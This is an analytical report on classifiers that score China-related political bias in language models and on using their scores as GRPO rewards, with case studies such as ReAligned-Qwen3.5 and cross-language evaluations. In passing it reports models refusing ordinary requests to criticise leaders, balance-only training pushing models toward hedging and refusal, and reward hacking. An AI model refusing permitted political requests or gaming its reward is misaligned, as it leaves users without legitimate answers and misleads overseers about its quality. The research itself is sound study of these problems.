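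Only one definition of bias includes refusal, but there is good evidence for treating refusal as a sign of Chinese censorship. When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the other models refused no more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general weakness in the Chinese models is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

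But American models also refuse to criticise Xi, and the reason may have little to do with Beijing. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of requests about freer ones. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi, all five about the Saudi crown prince and all five about the king of Thailand.

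This looks more like caution about criticism in countries that punish it than like loyalty to China. The Oversight Board could not establish the cause, and it warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour. Whatever the cause, a refusal to criticise Xi leaves the user without the criticism, which is a reason to mark it down. But "refusal" would be a more accurate label than "China-biased", and it would also cover refusals to criticise the Thai king.

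The phrase about human rights criticism causes a different problem, because the definition applies whether or not the criticism is accurate. An answer on Xinjiang that began with the UN human rights office's finding of possible crimes against humanity would meet the definition of Western bias. One that mentioned the finding only briefly at the end might meet the definition of China bias, since it could be said to play down criticism. Neither definition describes an answer with the right emphasis. In the card's example, the statement that many have condemned China's treatment of Uyghurs as genocide can be true whether or not a court would call the treatment genocide.

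Hartford could reply that "Western-biased" uses "bias" in the neutral sense of a direction, not as a criticism. That would be consistent, but "China-biased" would then not be a criticism either, and a developer would need another reason to train a model away from one class and towards the other. Lazarus-Ai calls the second class "internationally contextualized", which makes a score that used to mean 90 percent likely to be biased sound like a mark of quality.

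### Why a score of 0.5 need not mean neutral

The model card interprets a score near 0.5 as "ambiguous or neutral framing". "Ambiguous" is fair, but "neutral" doesn't follow. A two-class classifier estimates which class a text belongs to, and the estimate depends on two things: how typical the text is of each class, and how many training texts each class had. Bayes' rule combines them. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other:

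odds of Western-biased = (how typical the text is of Western-biased texts ÷ how typical it is of China-biased texts) × (Western-biased share of the training data ÷ China-biased share)

For a text equally typical of both classes, the first ratio is 1. If the training data are split evenly, the second ratio is also 1, so the odds are 1 and the score is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If 80 percent of the training texts are Western-biased, the second ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so the odds are 4 and the same text scores 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.

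| The text is | Score with an even mix | Score with 80% Western-biased | Score with 20% Western-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as typical of China-biased texts | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Equally typical of both | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Four times as typical of Western-biased texts | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The 80 to 20 mix adds about 1.39 to every text's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, where 0 means that both classes are equally likely), so a user who knows the mix can remove its effect. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, builds a method on this fact. One of the paper's examples is a diagnostic system trained on a specialist hospital's patients, many of whom have the disease, and then used in ordinary clinics, where few do. Only the second ratio in the formula needs to change for the clinics. *Analysis and Comparison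 of Classification Metrics* (2022) adds that if a developer gives the classes different weights during training, those weights replace the mix.

Hartford publishes neither the mix nor any weights, which makes the Belt and Road example hard to interpret. Its score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. With an even mix, the text would be four times as typical of the Western-biased class as of the other. If 80 percent of the training texts were Western-biased, it would be equally typical of both. If only 20 percent were, it would be 16 times as typical of the Western-biased class. The card describes the probabilities as calibrated, which should mean that about 80 percent of the texts scoring 0.80 carry the Western-biased label. Even if that is true of the test set, it would not be true of a collection with a different mix.

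A text unlike anything in the training data can get any score. A soup recipe is very unlikely in either class, but the formula uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. If the recipe were a one-in-a-trillion text for the China-biased class and a one-in-a-billion text for the Western-biased class, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 in favor of Western-biased, and an even mix of the classes would give a score of 0.999. In practice, the score would depend on whatever stray features the classifier had learned to use. The same could happen to Answer B if the training data contained hardly any balanced answers.

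Even a score that really is 0.5 does not show that a text is neutral. An answer that opens with the state slogans of A and closes with the accusations of C might score 0.5 because the two halves cancel out. A text might also score 0.5 because the labellers had split texts of its kind evenly between the classes.

### Other ways to divide the answers

A developer who wants a classifier to recognise balanced answers must give it some way to represent them. The table compares three designs with Hartford's on the four invented answers about the Belt and Road. The results are inferences from the definitions, since nobody has trained these classifiers on the same data.

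| Answer | Two classes | Third class for balance | One score per direction | Separate scores for facts, wording and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: state framing as fact | China-biased | China-biased | High for Chinese state framing | Some facts, slanted wording |
| B: competing views with evidence | Probably Western-biased, because it contains "debt-trap diplomacy" | Balanced | Low for both | Most facts, with loaded phrases attributed |
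| C: "debt trap" as fact | Western-biased | Western-biased | High for Western institutional framing | A disputed claim as fact, slanted wording |
| D: refusal | China-biased | Depends on the instructions | Low for both, unless refusal counts | A refusal, with no facts and no slanted wording |

The smallest change would be to add a third class for balanced text. The classifier would then learn from examples what balance looks like, and the developer wouldn't have to infer it from a middling score. But the labellers would need a definition of balance, and some texts that sound balanced are not. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts false balance as one of the ways an answer can promote the official narrative. The mix of training texts would still affect the scores.

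If each direction has its own score, the two scores no longer have to add up to 1. An answer that combined A and C could then score high on both, and B could score low on both. Huang and colleagues used a version of this when they had GPT-4o grade Chinese propaganda and anti-US sentiment separately, though hostility to the United States is not the reverse of Chinese state framing. Hartford's existing labels would not be enough to train such a classifier, because each assigns a text to only one class and does not record whether it also slants the other way.

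Separate scores for facts, wording and refusal take the most work, but they distinguish faults that a single label combines. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a similar evaluation, which the AI company Nous Research built for a model it had retrained from Alibaba's Qwen. The evaluation has 803 prompts on subjects such as free expression and surveillance, each with two to four facts that the answer should contain. An LLM judge marks each fact as stated, missed or contradicted, which gives a score from 0 to 5, and a single contradiction reduces it to 0. A second score, from 0 to 2, records whether the answer adopts the Chinese state's account as its own. For any second score above 0, the judge must quote the offending phrase. An answer that quotes the official account to identify it as such doesn't count as adopting it.

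Under these rules, a refusal and a flat denial both score 0 for facts, but only the denial is marked as propaganda. Using two scores also separates models that a single score might rank equally or in the wrong order. GLM 5.3 averaged 3.10 for facts and Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 2.58, but GLM adopted the state's account in 15 percent of its answers, compared with 0.5 percent for Gemma. The weakness is that Nous Research scores only bias toward the state's account. Answer C would get a clean propaganda score, and it would lose marks for facts only if it omitted or contradicted a listed fact.

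A factual score also catches answers that fit neither of Hartford's definitions. Pan and Xu received an answer from one Chinese model that identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That answer hides who Liu was without defending the government or repeating its position on him.

Counting refusals and state-aligned framing in one class can also hide a change over time. Yang and colleagues tested nine models that read images as well as text, on subjects such as the 1989 protests and Xinjiang, and scored refusal, facts and state-aligned framing separately. Across four generations of Qwen, state-aligned framing rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 percent of answers, while refusals went from 9.0 to 5.4, 2.0 and 4.6 percent. Between the first two generations, a single China-biased class would have shown a slight improvement,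 from 13.8 to 12.6 percent if no answer had both faults, even though framing had become more common than refusal. The generations differ in size and design, so the figures don't establish why framing increased. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but it is harder for them to notice slanted framing in a fluent answer, such as one that calls a detention centre a school.

Framing is hard to label even when it is scored separately. Three human experts checked a sample of 200 answers for Yang and colleagues. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.97 on refusal, 0.62 on facts and 0.39 on framing. The two LLM judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned. A developer with a limited budget for human labellers should therefore probably spend most of it on framing and leave refusals to a model. Human labelling may also be more affordable than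 a collection of 1.5 million texts suggests. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 texts per model, although recognising an author is probably easier than recognising a slant.

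## Using the score to train a language model

A classifier's score affects a language model only after a developer turns it into a reward. The developer can use the score as it is, reverse it, reward scores near the middle, or reward every score above a threshold. Each choice trains the model to behave differently, even though the classifier and its definition of bias stay the same.

### From score to advantage

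GRPO compares an answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt by converting it into an "advantage", which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the formula that *DeepSeekMath* introduced:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

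*OR Else* (2026) explains that an answer has a positive advantage if it scores above the group's mean and a negative one if it scores below.

Suppose a model wrote the four answers about the Belt and Road as one group. The classifier's probability for "Western-biased" is 0.9 for C, which presents the debt trap as fact, 0.5 for B, which sets out competing views, and 0.1 for both A, which repeats state framing, and D, which refuses. The scores and answers are invented. If the developer uses the probability as the reward, the mean is 0.4, and the rewards of C, B, A and D differ from it by 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. The squared differences average 0.11, so the standard deviation is about 0.33. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.51 for C, +0.30 for B, and −0.90 each for A and D.

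Some programs divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which would reduce C's advantage to +1.31. That changes the strength of the training but not which answers it makes more likely.

The formula divides by the standard deviation, so only the relative spacing of the scores matters. If all four answers were nearly balanced and scored 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.48, their advantages would again be +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training would push as hard on a difference of a few hundredths, which might be classifier noise, as on the difference between an accusation and a refusal.

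The formula also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Answer C gives the correct date, 2013, for the start of Chinese lending under the programme, and training reinforces that date along with the claim that Beijing wants to seize ports. The model can learn to treat the two differently only through other groups, where one appears without the other.

### What four reward rules teach

The table shows the advantages under four rules, where p is the probability of "Western-biased".

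| Reward | A: state framing as fact | B: competing views with evidence | C: "debt trap" as fact | D: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Western score, p | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| Its opposite, 1 − p | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 | +0.90 |
| Closeness to 0.5, 1 − 2\|p − 0.5\| | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Rewarding the Western score teaches the model to write C. B gains a little at first because it scores higher than the refusal and the state framing. But as training makes those rarer, B is compared mostly with C. In a group of two Bs and two Cs, the mean score is 0.7, so each B has an advantage of −1 and each C has +1. Training would then make B, the balanced answer, less likely, although GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model might slow this down.

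Rewarding the opposite reverses every sign. A developer who wanted a model to defend the Chinese government's position might choose this rule, but D gains exactly as much as A because the classifier puts refusals and state framing in one class. The model could learn either to defend Beijing or to refuse to discuss it, depending partly on which kind of answer it wrote more often before training. Even a company following China's national standard would not want the model to refuse, since the standard allows few refusals of ordinary questions about Chinese politics.

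Rewarding closeness to 0.5 solves the problem only if balanced answers score near 0.5, which depends on the mix of texts in the classifier's training data. With the scores above, B earns the full reward of 1 and the other answers earn 0.2. Suppose those scores came from a classifier trained on an even mix. If 80 percent of its training texts had been Western-biased instead, the same answers would score 0.97 for C, 0.80 for B and 0.31 for A and D. The advantages would then be −1.60 for C, −0.09 for B and +0.85 for A and D, so a developer who meant to reward neutrality would be reinforcing state framing and refusals. Hartford does not publish the mix for the ReAligned Classifier, so readers cannot tell whether it carries this risk.

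The Western score is less sensitive to the mix. Changing the mix moves every score in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged. If the developer rewards the log-odds instead of the probability, the mix has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every answer's reward and the formula subtracts the mean.

With a threshold of 0.5, B and C gain equally and A and D lose. The rule never favors C over B, and once every answer in the group passes, the equal rewards no longer change the model. Whether the model ends up writing mostly B or mostly C then depends largely on its earlier training. The rule also depends on 0.5 being the right cutoff. If only 20 percent of the classifier's training texts had been Western-biased, B would score 0.20 and lose along with A and D.

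For a developer who has only this classifier and wants frank answers without a Western slant, the threshold is probably the safest of the four rules. Rewarding scores close to 0.5 is a better goal, but the developer would first need to check how the classifier scores answers that people have judged to be balanced.

### Rewarding the middle in practice

Researchers were rewarding language models for middling scores before chat assistants became common. In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that often continued neutral prompts with liberal opinions. They trained two classifiers on articles from ten American news outlets, including CNN, Fox News and Breitbart, and labelled each article by its outlet's ideology. As GPT-2 wrote, an algorithm adjusted its internal state to bring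 the first classifier's probability closer to 0.5, while limiting how far the text could drift from what GPT-2 would otherwise have written. They used the second classifier to measure the result.

"Indirect bias" measures how much the political score of the text depends on a detail in the prompt, such as the name of a state. Averaged over prompts about people, places and topics, it fell from 1.313 to 0.339. It does not measure which way the text leans, so a model that wrote equally liberal text about every state would score zero. "Direct bias", which compares prompts that mention Democrats with prompts that mention Republicans, fell from 1.074 to 0.289.

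People noticed a smaller change. Liu and colleagues had 170 participants rate the text from 1 (extremely unbiased) to 7 (extremely biased), and the average fell from 4.72 to 4.25. The classifier that measured the fall of about three-quarters had learned from the same news articles as the classifier that guided the writing, so the two probably relied on many of the same cues. The effect on fluency is also unclear. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, more than doubled, but readers found the adjusted text easier to read than the original.

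The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a much more capable version in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). An LLM judge places each answer between a left-wing text and a right-wing one. The framing reward is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for one that leans somewhat and 1 for one that leans as far as either text. The trainer multiplies this by a helpfulness score, which is 0 for an unhelpful answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for a substantive answer.

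With A and C as the two texts, and a judge that rated A, B and C substantive, B would earn 12, A and C would earn 3 each, and D would earn nothing. The advantages would be +1.67 for B, −0.33 for A and C, and −1.00 for D. Refusal would therefore score worst, whereas under the simpler rule of closeness to 0.5 it scores no worse than slant. The reward still has a gap, because an answer that said only that opinions about the Belt and Road differ could get 4 for balance and 1 for fence-sitting. Their product is 4, slightly more than A or C would earn.

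The researchers therefore used a separate reward for helpfulness alone on half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts. It ranged from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. They report that training only for balance pushes a model towards hedging and refusing, while training only for helpfulness teaches it to argue whichever side the prompt asks for.

They used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then graded the finished model on pairs of requests about opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. The score for using similar rhetoric on both sides rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and the helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other companies' current models reached 47.4 and 87.6. Grading with a different company's model is a real safeguard, and the trained model also had the best average when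 Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models did the grading. Some test requests had almost the same wording as the training prompts, which probably helped. But the model also improved from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, whose requests look quite different.

The choice of the two end texts can still distort the reward. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to write pairs of texts with subtle left and right slants, the two texts were hard or impossible to tell apart in 55 percent of the pairs. They used Gemini's pairs instead, 94 percent of which were clearly different. They also dropped regional conflicts that do not fit the American left and right. The method should transfer to China if someone writes suitable pairs, but the researchers did not test this.

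### How ReAligned-Qwen3.5 used the classifier

Hartford also created ReAligned-Qwen3.5, a family of models retrained from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with the help of the ReAligned Classifier. Lazarus-Ai, where Hartford is chief scientist, describes the training in this order:

1. Prompt filtering. The company kept only the sensitive prompts on which the original model's answers had failed the classifier. They cover what it calls hard, soft and situational censorship.
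2. Supervised fine-tuning. The model learned to imitate direct, factual answers to the remaining prompts.
3. GRPO with four rewards. One comes from the classifier. The second rewards refusals of genuinely harmful requests that are not political, the third penalises formulaic AI prose, and the fourth rewards coherence.

The second step may matter as much as the classifier. The example answers give the model its first alternatives to a refusal and influence whether those alternatives look more like B or C. Lazarus-Ai does not state who wrote the example answers.

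In the third step, only the classifier's reward concerns political framing. B and C are both coherent and harmless, so the other three rewards should differ little between them. Lazarus-Ai does not publish the weights of the four rewards or the exact rule for the classifier's reward. It writes that this reward goes to answers "classified as internationally contextualized", which could mean a threshold, but it also recommends using the classifier's probabilities as a continuous reward. B and C would receive the same classifier reward under a threshold, while C would receive a higher one if the reward were continuous.

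Lazarus-Ai uses the name "Internationally contextualized" for the class that Hartford calls "Western-biased". Its target is "International Institutional Consensus", which it describes as answers grounded in historical evidence, international reporting, human rights documentation, academic consensus and open discussion. B fits this description better than C, because researchers have disputed the debt-trap theory. But the reward comes from a classifier whose definition lists "debt-trap diplomacy" as a sign of the class that now earns the reward. If the classifier follows its definition, it can favor answers that fit the target less well.

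The change of name does not affect what the classifier computes. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so rewarding an answer for being less China-biased is the same as rewarding it for being more Western-biased. A classifier with a separate score for each direction would let the developer penalise Chinese state framing without also rewarding Western framing.

Hartford justifies the project by arguing that Chinese models already contain a lot of information about subjects such as Tiananmen, which post-training suppresses or reframes. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, offers some support. It tested DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor, and V3 censored only about 13 percent of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because the prompts were chosen based on R1's censorship and not V3's.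 Still, the two models are closely related, so the difference is easier to explain by later training than by missing knowledge.

There is also a practical argument for accepting some Western slant. Someone who asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989 learns more from an answer with a loaded phrase than from a refusal. Lazarus-Ai is open about the choice, writing that "all alignment choices involve values" and that the same method could steer a model in other directions.

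The company reports the following results on its "Ideological Bias Benchmark", where lower is better:

| Type of prompt | Original Qwen3.5 | ReAligned-Qwen3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 84.2% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard censorship | 98.1% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Soft censorship | 81.4% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Situational censorship | 73.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

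A fall from 84.2 to 4.1 percent is far too large to be chance, and it almost certainly means that the model refuses less. What else it means depends on who or what graded the answers, which is not given on the page. If the grader was the ReAligned Classifier, the figures show that training raised the score it was designed to raise, and the result would look the same whether the model had learned to write B or C. The page also gives one set of results for the whole family, without the size of the model tested. The two American models date from 2024, and their low scores suggest that the benchmark measures Chinese censorship rather than bias in general, so a model that called every Chinese loan a debt trap might do very well.

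Lazarus-Ai acknowledges that the model may overcorrect towards Western institutional framing, that less censorship does not guarantee accuracy, and that behaviour may vary between languages. It also recommends human evaluation to check for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* reduces this risk by continuing to train the reward model as the language model changes. Lazarus-Ai describes no such step, so its classifier may have scored answers unlike those it was trained on.

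Nobody seems to have published an independent test of ReAligned-Qwen3.5, probably because the model has attracted little attention so far. The 2B version had 38 downloads in the month shown on its page. The benchmark is therefore the only numerical evidence of what the training did.

### Two other designs

Perplexity made more limited use of a classifier for R1 1776, using it to find prompts on about 300 censored topics but not to rate which way an answer leaned. According to the company's description on Ollama, a library of downloadable models, the 40,000 selected prompts came from users who had agreed to let Perplexity train on them, and the company left out prompts with personal information. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on curated question-answer pairs.

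Neither account mentions a reward for framing. Without one, training doesn't constantly push the model towards the end of a scale, because a model that imitates answers like B isn't rewarded for going further and writing C. The values enter through the list of topics and the curated answers instead. If the answers were slanted, the model would learn the slant directly, and the classifier's accuracy would not reveal it.

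Perplexity describes the finished model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but when it tested for censorship, it checked only for evasive or sanitised answers. The company reports that the model did about as well as the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning, so the retraining does not seem to have damaged its other abilities.

Unlike ReAligned-Qwen3.5, Perplexity's model has had outside scrutiny. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) introduced a method for finding subjects that a model refuses to discuss, and tested it on several models, including Perplexity's. It found that quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs less memory to run, could significantly change the model's behaviour and undermine claims that its censorship had been removed. Many people run quantized versions of large models, so results from the original version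 may not describe the answers they get.

The second design also uses GRPO with a classifier, as Lazarus-Ai did, but defines bias differently. In *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, Deng and Ji (2025) aim to reduce discrimination as it occurs in Chinese society. They argue that most bias research reflects Western concerns, especially race and gender, and neglects prejudice against people from particular Chinese regions or in particular occupations. They had DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Claude generate 3,000 to 4,000 questions and answers in English, and researchers labelled each pair as neutral or discriminatory. A classifier trained on these labels correctly classified 99.7 percent of the held-out validation examples.

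The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, which wrote four short answers to each prompt. The main reward, for fairness, was the classifier's probability that an answer was neutral. Five other measures covered relevance to the question, length, fluency, copying from the prompt and repetition. The fairness reward made up a third of the total early in training, half in the middle and nearly two-thirds at the end, so training first emphasized writing acceptable answers and then increasingly emphasized making them fair.

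The fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93, relevance rose from 0.81 to 0.84, and fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87. The extra rewards seem to have kept the answers readable and on topic. The fairness result is harder to interpret, because the classifier that supplied the reward also appears to have scored the finished model, and Deng and Ji report no ratings by people. Liu and colleagues found a much smaller improvement in readers' judgments than in a classifier's scores, and the same could be true here.

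The two GRPO projects treat refusals differently. Hartford's classifier counts a refusal to discuss Tiananmen as China-biased. A refusal to discuss people from a Chinese province contains no prejudice, so Deng and Ji's classifier would probably score it as neutral. Their relevance reward would penalize the refusal, but by the end of training that reward makes up only about 11 percent of the total. A developer who combined the two classifiers would have to decide which reward should take priority when a question concerns both an ethnic minority and the government.

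### When a slant in the reward does not reach the model

A language model does not always acquire the preferences of the reward model used to train it. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested the reward model behind Starling, an open assistant, on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with 181 countries filled in as answers. On average, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4 percent of the other countries. Among the countries in Gallup's polls of Americans, its ranking closely matched American opinion, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll.

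Starling's own ranking had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled those of other models built on the same base model, Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the training prompts probably included no questions about countries, so the reward could not have shaped Starling's answers to them.

This explanation fits how rewards work. A reward can change a model's preference between countries only if the model writes answers that favour different countries and the reward model scores them differently. Prompts about homework and code will rarely produce such answers. GRPO also subtracts the mean score of a group of answers from each answer's score, so a preference that raises every score in the group by the same amount cancels out.

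The finding has limits. Ryan and colleagues inferred Starling's preferences from the probability it assigned to set sentences about each country, not from the answers it would write. They also worked with finished models and could not repeat the training with a different reward. And although this particular preference did not pass from the reward model to the assistant, post-training as a whole did bring models closer to American opinion in the same study. On survey questions about global issues, the base version of Llama 2 agreed with Americans 1.4 percentage points more than with Chinese respondents, and the gap grew to 3.1 points in the assistant version.

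Newer evidence shows that a reward can also affect questions it never covered. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* rewarded balanced descriptions and helpful answers, but did not reward any choice between policies. After training, the model's choices between pairs of US policy proposals had still moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The politicians' positions are approximate because they come from another language model's imitation of them. The model's choices between hypothetical outcomes also changed. Before training, they implied that it valued white people's lives about 38 times as much as those of other racial groups on average, compared with about 3 times as much afterwards.

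The prompts probably explain the difference from Starling. The Center for AI Safety trained its model on about 500 contested political topics, which were close enough to policy choices for the effect to spread. ReAligned-Qwen3.5 is much closer to that case than to Starling, because its developer deliberately kept the prompts for which the classifier flagged the original model's answers. Any Western slant in the classifier therefore had a good chance of carrying over into the model's answers about China. It may also have changed how the model writes about other governments that the West criticises, such as those of Russia and Iran.

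## Testing what the trained model has learned

A reward can change a model's answers on subjects the reward never covered, so a developer has to test the trained model as well as the classifier. Researchers have compared models by country of origin, by prompt language, and before and after post-training, and their results show which comparisons a test needs.

### The language of the question

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American models (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3) write about 60 political issues. Thirty issues, such as cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs, concern China and came from American news coverage. The other 30, such as American policy on Taiwan, concern the United States and came from Chinese coverage. Lim and Röttger put each issue into 100 everyday writing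 requests, such as requests for a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. With three versions of each issue and two languages, that made 36,000 prompts for each model.

An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as purely favourable, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly critical, purely critical or a refusal. To choose the judge, Lim and Röttger had people label 500 of the texts. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese, and Gemini scored 0.81 out of 1 against their final labels. The table shows the results for the China-related issues and combines the two critical labels.

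| Model | Purely favourable, English → Chinese | Critical, English → Chinese | Refusals, English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% → 22.1% | 33.4% → 17.9% | 1.4% → 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% → 16.7% | 39.7% → 32.6% | 1.5% → 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% → 30.2% | 34.1% → 14.8% | 0.5% → 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% → 29.5% | 27.1% → 10.8% | 1.7% → 5.3% |

All four models, including the two American ones, wrote more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. In English, DeepSeek-V3 was about as critical of China as GPT-4o-mini, so a tester who used only English would have seen little difference between them.

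Some of the change is unrelated to China, because purely favourable texts also became more common in Chinese on the US-related issues, by 5 to 8 percentage points for every model. If the models write more favourably in Chinese whatever the topic, that could account for about half of Llama's 9.7-point rise on China, but only about a quarter of DeepSeek's 19.3-point rise. This estimate is rough because the US-related issues include closer ties between China and Russia, and a text that welcomes those ties is hardly favourable to the United States.

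To compare the effects of language and origin, Lim and Röttger used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of percentages are. For each label, the calculation compares its share in each set, p, with the average of the two shares, m:

divergence = ½ × (sum of p × ln(p ÷ m) for the first set) + ½ × (the same sum for the second set)

Purely favourable texts make up 0.109 of DeepSeek's English set and 0.302 of its Chinese set, so the average share, m, is about 0.206. The English term is 0.109 × ln(0.109 ÷ 0.206) = −0.069 and the Chinese term is 0.302 × ln(0.302 ÷ 0.206) = 0.116. The terms for all six labels add up to 0.057 in English and 0.049 in Chinese, and the average of these two sums is the divergence, about 0.053. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.013. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with no label in common.

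Lim and Röttger calculated the divergence separately for each issue. On average, it was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so language mattered slightly more overall. Language also mattered more for texts about Xi Jinping's approach to governing, but a model's country of origin mattered more for texts about US influence in Latin America.

The measure doesn't record the direction of a change, so a model that became harsher about China in Chinese could score the same as one that became kinder. It also treats the labels as unordered, so a move from "purely favourable" to "mostly favourable" counts as much as a move to "purely critical". Because it has no reference point, a large divergence shows that readers of two languages get different accounts, but not which account is closer to the evidence.

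Translation may explain some of the gap. For three of the four models, "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" was among the five issues with the largest difference between languages. The English phrase suggests covert manipulation, but the Chinese translation can also mean ordinary efforts to gain influence abroad, so the models may have been answering slightly different questions.

For refusals, by contrast, Pan and Xu found far larger differences between Chinese and other models than between Chinese and English prompts to the same model. They asked directly about dissidents, protests and other censored subjects, which probably explains why the DeepSeek model they tested refused about 36 percent of questions in Chinese, while the one Lim and Röttger tested refused under 4 percent of writing requests.

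### Before and after post-training

Finished models differ in both their pretraining text and their post-training, and Lim and Röttger could not separate their effects. Bladon and Bent came closer by comparing seven pairs of base and post-trained models. Their test used 79 invented conflicts and 28 pairs of countries, with the countries in each pair as options A and B. For pairs that included China, the score is the log-odds of the answer favouring China, averaged over both orders of the countries.

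Averaging the log-odds from both orders removes any tendency to pick the first option. Suppose a model gives China a probability of 0.9 when China is option A and 0.6 when it is option B. The log-odds are ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41, which average to 1.30, or odds of about 3.7 to 1 in China's favour. A model that always gave option A a probability of 0.9 would score 2.20 in one order and −2.20 in the other, which average to 0.

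On this scale, Qwen 2.5 moved from −0.15, which is not reliably different from neutral, to +2.91. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side. Of the other three Chinese models, GLM 4 and Baichuan 2 did so but finished close to neutral, and Yi 1.5 was the exception, moving slightly against China.

If each of the seven models had been equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur in 16 of 128 cases (p = 0.125). A second test, which accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. The GLM pair is also doubtful, because its base model scored −1.47, far from the others, and Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already been trained on some instruction data. Without GLM, five of six models fit the pattern, and the first test gives p = 0.22.

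The main analysis uses only 31 of the 79 conflicts. A model that favours China should name China when asked who acted more justifiably and the other country when asked who acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent kept the conflicts in which at least 70 percent of model-language combinations switched answers this way. The filter removes answers driven by wording, but it could also exaggerate the preferences, since it selects conflicts on which models are consistent. With a threshold of 50 percent, 75 conflicts qualify and the effects point in the same direction.

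All the models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the conflicts do not include Taiwan, Tiananmen or Xinjiang. The result also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, its score fell from 2.91 to 0.84, or odds of 2.3 to 1, and its actual choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. The score for Google's Gemma 4 moved further from zero, from −1.01 to −4.65. A probability read from a single token therefore does not reliably predict the answers people see.

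The paper's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, claims more than this evidence shows. Bladon and Bent compared each model before and after all of its post-training, which can involve annotators, LLM judges, classifiers, rewards and example answers (which are also data). They acknowledge that they can't identify which component mattered, or whether any lab intended the shift.

Direct evidence shows that pretraining data can matter too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave Llama 2 extra pretraining on Chinese news scripted by the government, then the usual post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had weaker effects.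 When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on the most scripted news called China a democratic country.

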